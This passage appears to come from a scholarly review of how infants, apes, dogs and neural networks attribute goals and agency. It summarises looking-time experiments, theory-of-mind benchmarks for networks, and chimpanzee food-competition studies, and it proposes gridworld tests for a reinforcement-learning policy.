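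The effect disappears if infants see only one toy during habituation and the second is added afterwards. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* gives two possible reasons. Infants may not attribute a goal to the reach because, without an alternative, it isn't a choice. Or they may attribute a goal but not know whether the actor would prefer the new toy.

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, identifies a more basic limit. Infants could pass Woodward's test by linking the hand with the ball, without understanding that the hand moves *in order to* get the ball. The result therefore counts against a motion model but does not rule out a behaviour rule such as "that hand ends up at that ball". Such a rule leaves out how the hand gets to the ball, which a goal model has to include.

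### Jumping over nothing

Gergely and colleagues had already tested expectations about means in 1995. In their animation, a small ball approached a big one by jumping over an obstacle between them. After habituation, they removed the obstacle and showed two endings. In one, the small ball made the same jump. In the other, it went straight to the big ball.

The infants had already seen the ball jump but had not seen it approach in a straight line. A motion model and the rule "this ball jumps" both predict another jump. Only an observer who relates the ball's movement to its destination and the obstacle should expect it to go straight. In this experiment and a 1999 follow-up, nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump.

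In the control condition, other infants habituated to the same jump, but with the obstacle behind the small ball, out of its way. They then saw the same two endings as in the main experiment and did not respond to the old jump as a violation. So infants do not simply enjoy watching jumps more than straight lines. A detour is evidence of a goal only if something makes it necessary, as the wall did in the agent-or-device calculation.

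Csibra describes two further experiments that support this reading. Woodward and Sommerville put two toys in separate transparent boxes, and a hand opened one box and took the toy inside. When they swapped the toys, twelve-month-olds expected the hand to go to the other box. The infants had no such expectation if the toys had always been in front of the boxes, so that opening a box achieved nothing. In the other experiment, a big ball chased a small one that slipped through a narrow gap. The big ball had to go around the barriers, and both balls left the screen before it caught the small one. The experimenters then widened the gap, and twelve-month-olds looked longer when the big ball still took the long way around. A rule that links an actor to the place where it ends up can't explain this, because the infants never saw where the chase ended.

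According to Csibra, infants represent a behaviour, an end state and the physical constraints together. The three fit together if the behaviour is an efficient way to reach the end state under those constraints, and an infant who knows two of them can work out the third. Csibra calls this the *teleological stance* and argues that it requires no understanding of desires or beliefs. This stance corresponds closely to a goal model.

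### Apes, monkeys and dogs

In *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions*, Kano and Call (2014) adapted Woodward's design for an eye tracker. Twenty-two bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans watched clips of a human hand grasping one of two objects. The objects then changed places, and the hand stopped halfway between them. The apes looked ahead to the object the hand had grasped before, rather than to that object's old location. They made no such prediction when a mechanical claw performed the same actions.

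Results from monkeys are similar but depend more on what the monkey already knows. *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* (Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde, 2014) summarises them. Marmosets attributed goals to other marmosets and to people, less so to a marmoset-like robot, and not at all to a black box. Rhesus macaques expected a person to reach for the object the person was facing, and treated human actions as goal-directed only if the actions were familiar.

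*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes a similar finding in infants. Three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things properly, wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. Afterwards they expected an actor to keep her goal, while infants without this practice had no expectation. But infants also attribute goals to boxes and to movements no human body could make, so having performed an action oneself can't be necessary, though it helps.

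Dogs are an interesting case because they often see people grasp things but can't do it themselves. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested them live, with a globe and a watering can. For 19 dogs, a woman repeatedly came in, crouched and touched one of the objects. For another 21, an experimenter behind a curtain used a long stick to push a black box into it. Then the objects changed places. Dogs that had watched the woman looked for 6.5 seconds when she went to the new object and 3.9 seconds when she went to the old one in its new place. Dogs that had watched the box looked for 4.1 seconds when it went to the new object and 5.6 seconds when it went to the old one, but that difference was not statistically reliable. The effect for the woman appeared only in the average over three trials of each type, not in the first trial.

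Lonardo, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Do dogs preferentially encode the identity of the target object*, did not find this effect. They trained 13 dogs to rest their heads on a chinrest and showed them Kano and Call's films without sound. When the hand stopped between the objects, the dogs spent 43% of their looking time on its old target, compared with 56% for the claw. Neither the difference between hand and claw nor the overall departure from 50% was reliable. The screen layout did affect the dogs, which favoured the old target when it was at the top. In a second experiment, a person and a self-moving box kicked toys, and the dogs' pupils and first glances suggested that they expected both actors to return to the same *place*.

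The most recent result differs again. *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026) used four live actors: a person, a small robot that had interacted with a person, a robot that started and sped up by itself, and a robot whose starts and turns the dogs had not seen. Each actor went to the same object ten times before the objects changed places. In all four groups, dogs looked more at the old target before the actor turned. They also looked at the old target longer when the actor went to the other object than when the actor went to the target.

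The first of these two measures is weak. An object becomes more interesting after something has approached it ten times, and a dog could stare at it for that reason alone. The second measure is better, because interest in the object doesn't explain why looking increased when the actor went elsewhere. However, Gedai and colleagues meant the fourth group as a control with no signs of animacy, but its robot also set off from rest and changed direction with no visible cause during the ten demonstrations, so the study had no actor that was clearly an object. By contrast, chimpanzees in the study by Rapport Munro and colleagues attributed agency to virtual animals but not to self-propelled shapes.

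The dog studies differ in whether the actor was live or filmed, whether the dogs saw three demonstrations or ten, and whether the actor touched or kicked the object, among other things, so it is unclear which difference matters. On balance, dogs probably can expect a person to return to the same object, but the effect is fragile. No one has shown with this method that dogs take the actor's means into account, and none of the three studies made a detour necessary and then unnecessary.

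### Novelty, and two measures that disagree

A simple preference for novelty does not easily explain these results, although dogs in particular like new objects. Both endings in Woodward's design contain something new, either the object or the path, and if new objects were simply attractive, they should also have attracted dogs watching a black box, which they didn't. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues acknowledge that dogs may instead have learned that people who pick up new things sometimes do something interesting with them, such as play or produce food. Their evidence against this, that most dogs stayed with their owners when allowed to explore afterwards, is suggestive at best. Novelty is a much weaker explanation for the obstacle experiment, because there the *familiar* movement held infants' attention.

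The two measures can also disagree in the same infant, which is a more awkward problem. Of the 24 infants who watched the fish, 19 looked longer when it changed its goal, but only 6 had looked ahead to the old goal in its new place. Daum and colleagues then ran a second experiment, on gaze alone, with several age groups. The table gives the percentage of test trials on which each group predicted that the fish would go to its old target or its old location. On the remaining trials, the participants made no prediction.

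| Age | Old target | Old location |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25 | 48 |
| 12 months | 27 | 42 |
| 24 months | 42 | 40 |
| 36 months | 58 | 27 |
| Adults | 59 | 15 |

Even adults predicted the old target only 59% of the time, so a modest score on this test doesn't show that someone lacks the concept of a goal. Daum and colleagues speculate that the two measures tap different brain pathways, one for what things are and one for where they are. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), in *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, support a simpler explanation. Infants in their study made goal-based predictions, but these took longer than predictions based on location. Infants who respond quickly may therefore rely on location, while looking-time measures allow the slower process to finish. However, Lonardo and colleagues point out that a later study failed to replicate the original finding of goal-based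 gaze in infants, so speed may not fully explain the difference.

### Networks trained to watch

The first well-known machine version came from Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*. Their network, ToMnet, learns to predict how other programs behave in gridworlds. One part condenses an actor's past episodes into a short list of numbers, called its "character". A second part does the same for the current episode so far. A third part uses both lists and the present scene to predict, for instance, the next move and which object the actor will take. ToMnet is trained on the actors' behaviour without being given their goals, and becomes good at drawing conclusions about a new actor from a few episodes. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that it learned to infer the goals of programs that plan their routes.

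The actors in its tests came from the same population as those in its training, so this is weak evidence compared with a held-out test. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) designed the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* to provide stronger evidence. In each episode, a network sees a simple shape move through a gridworld eight times, then one of two endings. The benchmark measures surprise as the network's largest prediction error at any step of the ending. The network gets a point if this error is larger for the ending that would surprise an infant, so guessing scores 50%.

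The tests include versions of Woodward's swap test and Gergely's obstacle test. Others check whether the network attributes a preference only to the actor that showed it, whether it predicts that an actor will go for its second choice when walls enclose the first, and whether it predicts that an actor will fetch a key only if a locked barrier is in the way. Another is based on the finding that infants expect nothing in particular of an actor that has taken needless detours from the start.

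Training consists of 28,000 easier episodes that show routes and preferences separately. In some, the actor finds its way to a single object. In others, it chooses consistently between two objects that are right next to it. Only the test requires a network to combine a preference with a route.

Gandhi and colleagues tried three networks, all with a design based on ToMnet. Two predicted the actor's next action, one of them with a recurrent memory for the eight earlier trials and one with a simpler summary of them. The third predicted the next video frame. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

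| Test | Action, simple | Action, recurrent | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its preferred object after a swap | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Preference belongs to this individual | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Takes the short route, not a detour of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| No efficiency expected of an inefficient actor | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Fetches the key only if the barrier blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

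The first row weakens the evidence for a goal model that the 99% scores would otherwise provide. In that row, the two recurrent networks expected the actor to go to the closer object about 70% of the time, whatever it had chosen in the eight earlier trials. The simple network scored far below chance, which is more informative than a score of 50% would have been. It had learned that the actor prefers a place, so it predicted the wrong object after a swap.

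The prediction "It will take the short way to the nearest object" contains an outcome and a means, so it is a sort of goal model, but it is the same one for every actor. It was also not a very good model, because the video network often predicted that actors would walk to an object completely enclosed by walls.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a second benchmark that appeared at the same time, contains 8,400 three-dimensional animations with walls, ramps, gaps and bridges. Two of its four scenarios are again the swap and the obstacle. In the third, an actor jumps behind a screen, which then falls to reveal whether there was anything to jump over. In the fourth, the actor clears a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but only a small one to reach another, and an observer should conclude that it prefers the first object.

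Shu and colleagues compared an extended ToMnet with BIPaCK, a model with built-in planning. BIPaCK tests many combinations of what the actor might value and how effortful it might find different movements. For each combination, it simulates the physics of the scene and plans the best path. If D is the distance between that path and the one the actor took, the combination gets a weight proportional to e^(−0.2D), so a perfect match has a relative weight of 1 and a path at distance 10 has about 0.14. The model then plans paths for the test scene using the combinations that gave the closest matches. Its surprise is the weighted average distance between those paths and the one the actor takes.

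| Accuracy | People | Extended ToMnet | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on every type of trial | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One type held out | – | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| One whole scenario held out | – | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The network did about as well as a person on the usual kind of test. Controls inside the benchmark show that it got 100% on two types of swap trial by predicting that the actor would avoid a difficult obstacle, which always stood in front of the less popular object. On the other two types, which lacked this cue, it got 57% and 67%. When trials about walking through walls were held out from training, it scored 5% on them, predicting that the actor would go straight through the wall.

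Shu and colleagues gave BIPaCK the exact positions of everything, a physics simulator and the assumption that actors want objects. Its success shows that a goal model is sufficient for these tests, but BIPaCK didn't have to learn one. *AGENT* and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark are both hard for learned models but manageable for models that start with the right assumptions. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) offers a model that starts with such assumptions for all five of the benchmark's task sets.

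The network scores date from 2021 and don't indicate how a network built in 2026 would score, but the way the networks failed is still relevant. Each one learned a cue that worked in training (the nearer object, the usual place, the easier obstacle), and only a test that separated the cue from the goal revealed this.

### A test for a policy that only learned to act

All of these networks learned to predict because their designers rewarded correct predictions, whereas the disc learned only to collect reward. Gandhi and colleagues say their benchmark is poorly suited to reinforcement learning because the networks in it can only watch. They included one network trained on rewards, but it learned to imitate the actor on the screen and did no better than the networks that copied actions directly. A test for the disc has to give it a task that depends on what the triangle will do next.

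One way is to let it get somewhere first.

1. Build a corridor that runs east to a junction six cells from the triangle's starting point. From the junction, three branches lead north, east and south, each five cells long. Put a mat on the third cell of each branch.
2. Train the disc on other layouts. It earns a point whenever it is already standing on a mat that another actor then crosses. As in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, keep the ingredients apart. Some games have one square and many walls, and the triangle takes a shortest route. Others have a green and a yellow square right beside the triangle, which sticks to one colour for the whole game. Add grey crates that slide along a fixed track wherever the squares are.
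3. Freeze the weights.
4. Put the green square at the end of the north branch and the yellow one at the end of the south branch. Hold the disc to one side, where it can see everything but earn nothing. Eight times, the triangle walks to the junction, turns north and takes the green square.
5. Swap the squares, then place the disc on the junction, three steps from every mat. The triangle sets off as usual. Record which mat the disc is on when the triangle is one cell short of the junction, and end the round there.
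6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, but at the swap also put a wall on the fourth cell of the south branch and open a passage from the end of the east branch around to the green square. The only way to green is now 15 steps long and starts by going east.
7. Repeat them once more with the passage open but without the wall. The direct way south, at 5 steps, is again the shortest.

The disc has to choose before the triangle turns, so it can't just follow the triangle. It earns nothing during the eight demonstrations, because a disc that had collected eight points on the north mat might go back there out of habit. Ending the round early keeps the disc from getting feedback. Daum and colleagues did this in their second experiment to get more than one usable trial per infant. The squares and mats are all equally far from the junction, because the 2021 networks strongly preferred whatever was closer.

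The possible mechanisms send the disc to different mats:

| How the disc predicts the triangle | Squares swapped | Wall and passage | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion model: it keeps heading east | East | East | East |
| Behaviour rule: it turns where it turned before | North | North | North |
| Behaviour rule: it enters the branch with its colour | South | South | South |
| Goal model: it takes the shortest way to green | South | East | South |

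Woodward's swap, in the first column, can't by itself distinguish the goal model from the rule about colours, which is Csibra's objection in another form. Adding the wall makes it possible to tell them apart. The last column detects a disc that has only learned to go east whenever a passage is open. A more elaborate motion model that had memorised the triangle's whole path would behave like the first of the two rules.

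For the matched control, a grey crate replaces the triangle in all eight demonstrations. The crate covers the same cells at the same speed and turns north at the same point, and the green square vanishes when the crate reaches it. Crates kept to their tracks throughout training, so the right answer for the crate is north in every column. A disc that goes to the goal model's mats for the triangle and north for the crate distinguishes the two. If it goes to the goal model's mats for both, it applies its goal model to anything that moves, as the dogs in the 2026 study may have done. The disc's earlier experience with crates also matters. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, infants' willingness to attribute a goal to a mechanical claw depended on whether the claw had earlier brought about a good or a bad outcome for someone.

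A frozen network with no randomness in its choices produces the same output every time it is given the same episode, so repeating an episode adds no information. The experimenter has to vary the scene instead. Turning the cross four ways, mirroring it and swapping the colours gives 16 versions. A disc that picked mats at random would match the goal model in 11 or more of them about 0.4% of the time. Several networks trained from different random starting weights would take the place of several animals.

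The same layout also allows measures of surprise. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a *value estimate*, V, alongside the policy. It predicts how much reward is still to come. After each step, the value-prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the experimenter puts the disc on the south mat, with the triangle one cell short of the junction and one point at stake. If V is accurate and there is nothing else to earn, it is roughly the probability that the triangle will come south. At V = 0.85, the error is about +0.15 if the triangle does come and −0.85 if it turns north. A disc that expected the triangle to turn north would have a V near zero on the same mat, and the sizes of the two errors would be the other way around.

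This measure detects only surprises that affect reward. If the disc is on the east mat, it loses its point whether the triangle goes north or south, so the error is the same either way, whatever the disc expected. In some systems, a separate network computes the value estimate, so the error doesn't reveal what the policy's own network represents.

Alternatively, a probe fitted on the training layouts as before can give a probability q for each branch. The surprise at what the triangle does is then −ln q, which is 0.16 for a branch with a probability of 0.85 and 2.3 for one with 0.1. The probe might compute the prediction itself, using information about squares and walls that the activations merely pass along. The experimenter should therefore fit an identical probe to an untrained network of the same design. Only the difference between the two probes' results is evidence of what the disc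 learned.

The disc's position is the most convincing measure because it shows the disc acting on a prediction. But the measures may well give different results, as they did for the infants who watched the fish. If the probe finds "south" in the activations while the disc waits on the north mat, the network may never use the information, or the information may arrive too late to act on. The slow predictions in Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward's study suggest testing this by starting the triangle twelve cells from the junction instead of six. A disc that was only short of time should then reach the south mat, while one that doesn't use the information should still go north.

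## How chimpanzees and policies decide what counts as an agent

A disc that uses triangles' goals to predict what they will do has to decide which other things on the grid to treat like triangles. Chimpanzees have the same problem with anything they meet for the first time. In an earlier study by Rapport Munro and colleagues, six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo competed on a touchscreen against a virtual elephant and a virtual gorilla. When they lost, they sometimes vocalised, spat or banged on the rival's image, which they had rarely if ever done after other touchscreen losses. Both rivals looked like animals and moved by themselves, so either feature could explain the outbursts.

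### Losing to a monkey and losing to a cube

The 2026 experiment separated animal appearance from movement. The same six chimpanzees touched the screen to walk an invisible player through a virtual arena, and they got fruit when the player bumped into a pig or a boar. Each chimpanzee faced four rivals: a capuchin, a rhesus macaque, a blue cube and a red pyramid. One monkey and one shape moved, while the other two rivals stayed still. Which ones moved varied between chimpanzees.

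The chimpanzee could not win the test trials. A moving rival started closer to the prey, set off when the chimpanzee's player did, and reached the prey first after about five seconds. A stationary rival stood beside the prey, which fell over after five seconds, before the player could reach it. The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee responded emotionally to the rival, such as by spitting at it or striking the screen within 3 cm of its image. Each chimpanzee did 20 sessions of 12 test trials, for a total of 240, or 60 per rival. In another 12 trials per session, the rival left the prey alone, so the chimpanzee could win.

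The chimpanzees responded more often to monkeys than to shapes (p = 0.004), and the difference was significant for five of the six individually. The effect of self-propulsion is unclear, since it fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) and only two chimpanzees showed it individually. The design may have exaggerated the effect, because trials with moving rivals lasted 30 seconds and trials with stationary ones lasted 20. The chimpanzees therefore had about 25 seconds to react after losing to a moving rival, but only 15 after losing to a stationary one. But with only six animals, a p-value of 0.06 doesn't show that movement has no effect.

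### Was it just frustration?

If the chimpanzees were only frustrated, they should have responded equally often to all four rivals, since they lost every test trial. They might instead have learned to associate the picture of a monkey with losing. Rapport Munro and colleagues think this unlikely, because three chimpanzees responded in their first session, two in their second and the last in its fourth, which would be very fast learning. In trials where the rival left the prey alone, the chimpanzees also responded 24 times to monkeys but only twice to shapes. Sometimes they went out of their way to bang on the monkey before collecting the prey.

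The 24 responses are good evidence that the chimpanzees were not simply reacting to a loss as it happened. The argument from speed is weaker, because all six had already lost prey to the elephant and the gorilla and could have arrived at the first session expecting to lose fruit to animal-shaped rivals. But the prey were animals too, and catching them brought fruit, so an animal shape alone did not predict losing. A better test would use chimpanzees whose first virtual rivals had been cubes.

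Rapport Munro and colleagues also acknowledge that the monkeys walked while the shapes glided, so the chimpanzees may have responded to the gait. Gait can't explain the responses to the stationary monkey, but its head bobbed slightly throughout. The coding was partly subjective because coders had to judge whether a chimpanzee hit the screen harder than it usually did. A second coder checked a fifth of the videos, and the agreement score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

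The most important limitation is that no shape moved in a way that only a goal would explain. The moving cube approached one kind of prey and moved away from the other, but always in a straight line. The researchers suggest testing a box that detours only when there is an obstacle, or one that exchanges sounds with an experimenter. The experiment shows a strong reaction to animacy, including to a monkey that only stood there. It is reasonable to suspect that the chimpanzees reacted this way because they attributed agency, but they never had to predict what a rival would do.

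### What infants go by

Newborns prefer to look at faces and self-propelled shapes, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) studied what infants treat as an agent by testing whether twelve-month-olds would look where an unfamiliar person or object "looked". Each of 83 infants faced a noisy, active person or object for a minute before it turned 45 degrees to one side. One group saw an adult stranger. The other four groups saw a soft, brown, shapeless object the size of a dog, which varied in whether it had a face and whether it responded to the infant.

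In Beier and Carey's (2013) summary of the result, infants followed the object's turn if it had a face, or if it had no face but had beeped and blinked a light in response to their sounds and hand waves. They did not follow the turn if the object had neither feature.

Contingent responses affect much younger infants too. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment by Watson in which two-month-olds could move a toy above their crib by moving their heads. They smiled and cooed at it, but infants who could not control their toy showed no comparable reaction. The paper presents this as evidence that young infants attribute agency to the toy. They may simply have enjoyed controlling it, and if they did attribute agency to it, they were wrong, because a toy on a switch has no goals. A policy that relied on contingency alone would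 also mistake an automatic door for an agent.

Infants need more than self-propulsion to treat an object as an agent. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* reports that infants of six and a half months looked longer when a person or a robot with a human-like face took an unnecessary detour, but not when a featureless block did. Robson and Kuhlmeier note that infants of the same age did attribute a goal to an unfamiliar non-human object that approached its target efficiently and by varied routes. Choosing between two targets can also be enough. In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) found that even five-month-olds attribute goals to non-human agents. But infants stop treating a moving object as an agent if a rod is attached to it and extends out of view, perhaps because something else could be pushing it.

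Infants do use self-propulsion, but partly to predict how an object will behave physically. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reports that five-month-olds were not surprised when a self-moving box reversed direction or stayed still after something hit it, but were surprised when a box that had moved only when pushed by a hand did so. *There's something inside* reports that infants expect a self-moving box to have insides only if it has fur or a person has interacted with it socially. Infants seem to distinguish self-moving objects from agents, and to accept quite different signs of agency.

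### Environments that label the agents

In most multi-agent environments, the policy doesn't have to decide what counts as an agent. A gridworld often gives the network a stack of layers, with one each for walls, food and other players. Other environments provide a list of numbers in which the same entries always hold player 1's coordinates. The LessWrong post *unsupervised agent discovery* points out that a label such as "player1_position" already assumes that there is an agent and that this variable belongs to it.

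If the corridor worked this way, the triangle would be in the players layer and the grey crate in the objects layer. The disc could then tell them apart before either moved. The disc might still have a goal model, but the programmer would have decided which things it applied to. The crate control in the junction test would show only that the disc treats the two layers differently.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, removed differences in appearance but kept the labels. Their program sat in the middle of a virtual room and chose where to look. Featureless spheres surrounded it. They stayed still, moved back and forth, wandered at random, visited objects, chased each other, or hid when the program stared at them. The program earned reward whenever its current prediction model did better than an average of its earlier versions. A still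 sphere soon stopped yielding reward because the program had nothing left to learn about it, and a randomly moving one yielded little because its motion had no pattern to learn. The program attended most to the spheres with animate behaviour. When Kim and colleagues rewarded prediction errors instead, it fixated on random motion.

The program also stopped attending to an animate sphere once it could predict the sphere's behavior. This suggests that it was tracking how much it could still learn, and a complicated clockwork toy might have held its attention just as well. The program also received the spheres' coordinates separately from those of other objects, along with information about which spheres interacted. The researchers first tried a prediction model that treated all the spheres together, but it did not work.

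### Policies and systems without labels

In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) trained artificial fish whose only input was the view from a small camera. Four orange fish grew up together in one virtual tank and four blue fish in another, rewarded only for encountering things they couldn't yet predict. The researchers then froze the networks and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, although three of the eight spent only 55% to 63%. Because the two shoals behaved identically, colour alone must have driven this preference. The researchers did not test whether fish raised with orange companions would still prefer orange if the orange objects drifted passively and the blue ones swam.

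In perceptual crossing, an experiment psychologists devised for people, participants can't use appearance to tell what is an agent. Two people each use a computer mouse to move along an invisible line. According to *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, they feel the same buzz when they cross the other person, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the other person's movements at a fixed distance. The shadow is a well-matched control because it moves just as the partner does, but the partner feels nothing when someone crosses it and so has no reason to turn back. According to *A Minimal Turing Test*, people could not consciously tell partner from shadow, but the two kinds of encounter produced different patterns of movement.

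In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) replaced both people with reinforcement learning policies. At each step, a policy received its position, its last action and reward, and whether it had just crossed something. Policies trained with a curiosity reward showed no overall preference for the partner, but they did prefer each other when rewarded for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced.

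That is close to what the reward requires, since a fixed object can't imitate anyone and a shadow offers only limited reward. The result shows that a policy can use a signal with only two values to find a responsive partner when its reward depends on doing so, but not that it would do so merely to predict better. Fernando and colleagues also trained the two policies together and do not expect the policies' skills to carry over to other partners.

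In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) built a system that identifies an agent without labels. It starts with the network of a program that has learned to collect food in a gridworld. It then watches another program head for the lower-left edge while a decoy wanders at random. The system predicts what happens next by assuming that something in the scene chooses actions for the states they lead to, and it adjusts the values of those states until its predictions fit. After 35 episodes, it could play the edge game nearly as well as the program it had watched. A crate sliding steadily towards the same edge would be harder to rule out than a random walker, but Kuhn and colleagues did not try one.

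Muppidi's undergraduate thesis *Learning to See Agents* also builds the assumption that things act into its model. After learning from raw video of an actor jumping over an obstacle, the model predicted a direct path once the obstacle was gone, as infants do. Adding the same training objective to multi-agent reinforcement learning improved final performance by 7.6%, so policies trained without it were apparently not learning everything useful about other agents from reward.

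### A test that crosses the cues

None of these experiments shows which cue a policy follows when appearance, movement and responsiveness conflict. Experiments can easily vary these cues together by accident. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) compares a ball pushed by a pendulum with a girl or a dog moving to one of two objects. The girl differs from the ball both in how she looks and in what makes her move, so either could explain a difference in what viewers predict.

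A test for the disc can use the junction with three branches and a mat in each.

1. Give the network the whole grid as a single colour picture, without separate layers.
2. Train the disc with two kinds of actor. Red triangles always enter the branch where the shortest open route to the green square begins, and they flash whenever the disc has just moved. Grey crates enter all three branches equally often, wherever the square is, and flash at unrelated times. The disc earns one point if it is on a mat when the actor crosses it, or two thirds of a point for going to a resting cell instead.
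3. Freeze the weights. Keep the disc in a small pen, where it can move about but earn nothing, while one actor makes nine walks. Rearrange the square, walls and passages before each walk, so that each branch is the right one three times. An actor that pursues the square gets all nine right. A drifter makes the same nine walks in a shuffled order and gets three right. End each walk at the mat, so that no wall beyond it stops a drifter.
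4. For actors that respond, make the flash follow the disc's own moves. For the others, replay the flashes from a different episode.
5. Rearrange the scene once more, release the disc, and record whether it goes to the mat in the right branch or to the resting cell.
6. Do this for all eight combinations of appearance, movement and response, in many layouts.

Shuffling the walks keeps the cells, turns and speed the same, and removes only their relation to the square. It also avoids the problem of walking and gliding, because triangles and crates move the same way. If the disc assigns probability p to the actor pursuing the square, the mat yields p + (1 − p)/3 points on average. This exceeds the two thirds of a point for resting only when p is above one half, so the disc should otherwise rest.

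The disc has seen only two of the eight combinations in training. The most informative of the other six are those with a single sign of agency:

| What the disc relies on | Crate that pursues the square | Triangle that drifts | Crate that drifts but responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Rest | Mat | Rest |
| Movement towards a goal | Mat | Rest | Rest |
| Contingent response | Rest | Rest | Mat |
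| Appearance or response | Rest | Mat | Mat |
| Any one of the three | Mat | Mat | Mat |
| More than one at once | Rest | Rest | Rest |

The disc will most likely rely on appearance, because colour is visible in the first frame and requires no memory. It might then predict triangles very well from their goals, but it would ignore a pursuer painted grey. A disc that relies on appearance or response would match the infants who followed the turn of the shapeless brown object. If the disc relies on movement, it has learned to detect the link between an actor's walks and the square, even though using colour would have earned it the same reward in training.

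If the disc relies on appearance, it might still be able to use movement, since nothing in its training required it to. The experimenter should therefore train a second network with colours and flashes unrelated to which actors pursue the square, then test it on actors of a colour it has never seen. If it goes to the mat for the pursuers and rests for the drifters, networks of this design can recognise a goal-directed actor from its movement, and the first network did not use movement because the colours made it unnecessary. If the second network also fails, it may only not have retained the earlier walks, which the experimenter can check by showing three walks instead of nine.

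The same test works in an environment with separate layers if the experimenter puts a drifter in the players layer and a pursuer in the objects layer. If the disc went to the mat in response to the drifter, that would be clear evidence that it relies on the label. Resting in response to the pursuer would be harder to interpret, because the part of the network that reads the objects layer has never had to process anything that pursues a goal.

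## Competing for food with a rival who cannot see it

The chimpanzees that spat at a virtual monkey never had to predict what it would do. Chimpanzees competing for real fruit with a stronger member of their group do have to, because the stronger animal takes nearly everything it can see and reach. In 2000, Hare, Call and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, used this to test whether a weaker chimpanzee takes its rival's view into account. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.)

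Two chimpanzees waited in rooms on either side of a middle room. One was *dominant*, meaning only that it usually won when the two competed for food, and the other was *subordinate*. Both could look under partly raised doors into the middle room, where an experimenter had put two pieces of food. In the main test, one piece lay in the open and the other lay behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. The experimenters then let both animals in, the subordinate slightly earlier. Subordinates took the hidden piece more often than the visible one. Call (2001) reports in *Chimpanzee social cognition* that this preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, although these chimpanzees had never competed around transparent barriers.

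### What the rival saw earlier

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, went on to test whether subordinates remember what a rival has seen. They used two opaque cloth bags as barriers and a single piece of fruit, always on the subordinate's side of one of the bags. The bags stood 2 m from the subordinate's door and only 1 m from the dominant's. The subordinate watched everything, and the experimenters varied what the dominant saw:

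- An *uninformed* dominant sat behind a closed door while they hid the fruit.
- A *misinformed* dominant watched them hide the fruit behind one bag. They then closed its door and moved the fruit to the other bag.
- An *informed* dominant served as the control for each of these conditions. It watched the hiding in one control, and both the hiding and the move in the other.

In every condition, the experimenters closed the dominant's door before releasing the subordinate. They opened it again when the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle room, or after 30 seconds. The subordinate therefore always saw the same scene of two bags, a piece of fruit and a closed door when it chose.

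Nine subordinates were tested in 33 pairings with dominants, with four trials per condition for each pair. Subordinates got more fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching control. In each comparison, the test statistic was the highest possible for eight animals, so all eight subordinates whose results differed between the conditions did better when the dominant lacked the information. The probability of this happening by chance in each comparison is 1 in 256. On some trials with an informed rival, subordinates stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, staring at the closed door opposite.

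The subordinates could not have been reading the rival's movements, because they had to set off before its door opened. They don't seem to have learned the right choice during the experiment either, since their results did not change reliably over the four sessions. Dominants that lacked the information failed to approach in 11% of trials, compared with 7.6% of control trials, so they were not noticeably easier opponents.

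Intimidation is harder to exclude. A dominant that watches someone hide fruit may look threatening, and that alone could keep the subordinate away. This would explain the result for uninformed dominants, who sat behind a closed door throughout. It explains the result for misinformed dominants less well, because they watched the first hiding, as informed ones did. Informed dominants also watched the move, though, so they had longer to look threatening. A dominant might also mark one bag as its own by staring at it. Hare and colleagues tested this in 2000 by putting food where only the dominant could see it. Subordinates chose at random, so the dominant's behaviour did not draw them to the food or keep them away.

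In a second experiment, a dominant watched experimenters hide the fruit. During a 90-second pause, the experimenters either left that dominant in place or exchanged it for another that had not seen the hiding. All seven subordinates whose results differed between the two conditions got more fruit against the newcomer. They could not have relied on the order in which doors opened and closed during the hiding, because it was the same in both conditions. The results still fit the sceptic's rule from the example of Joe and Mary, that rivals who were present and facing the food tend to go for it.

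A third experiment used two pieces of fruit. The dominant either saw the experimenters hide only one piece or didn't see them move one. Subordinates showed no reliable preference for the piece whose location the dominant didn't know. Keeping track of two pieces may have been too much for them, but the dominants had also started following the subordinate to whichever bag it approached first. They did this in 34% of trials, and when they did, it made no difference what they knew about the fruit's location.

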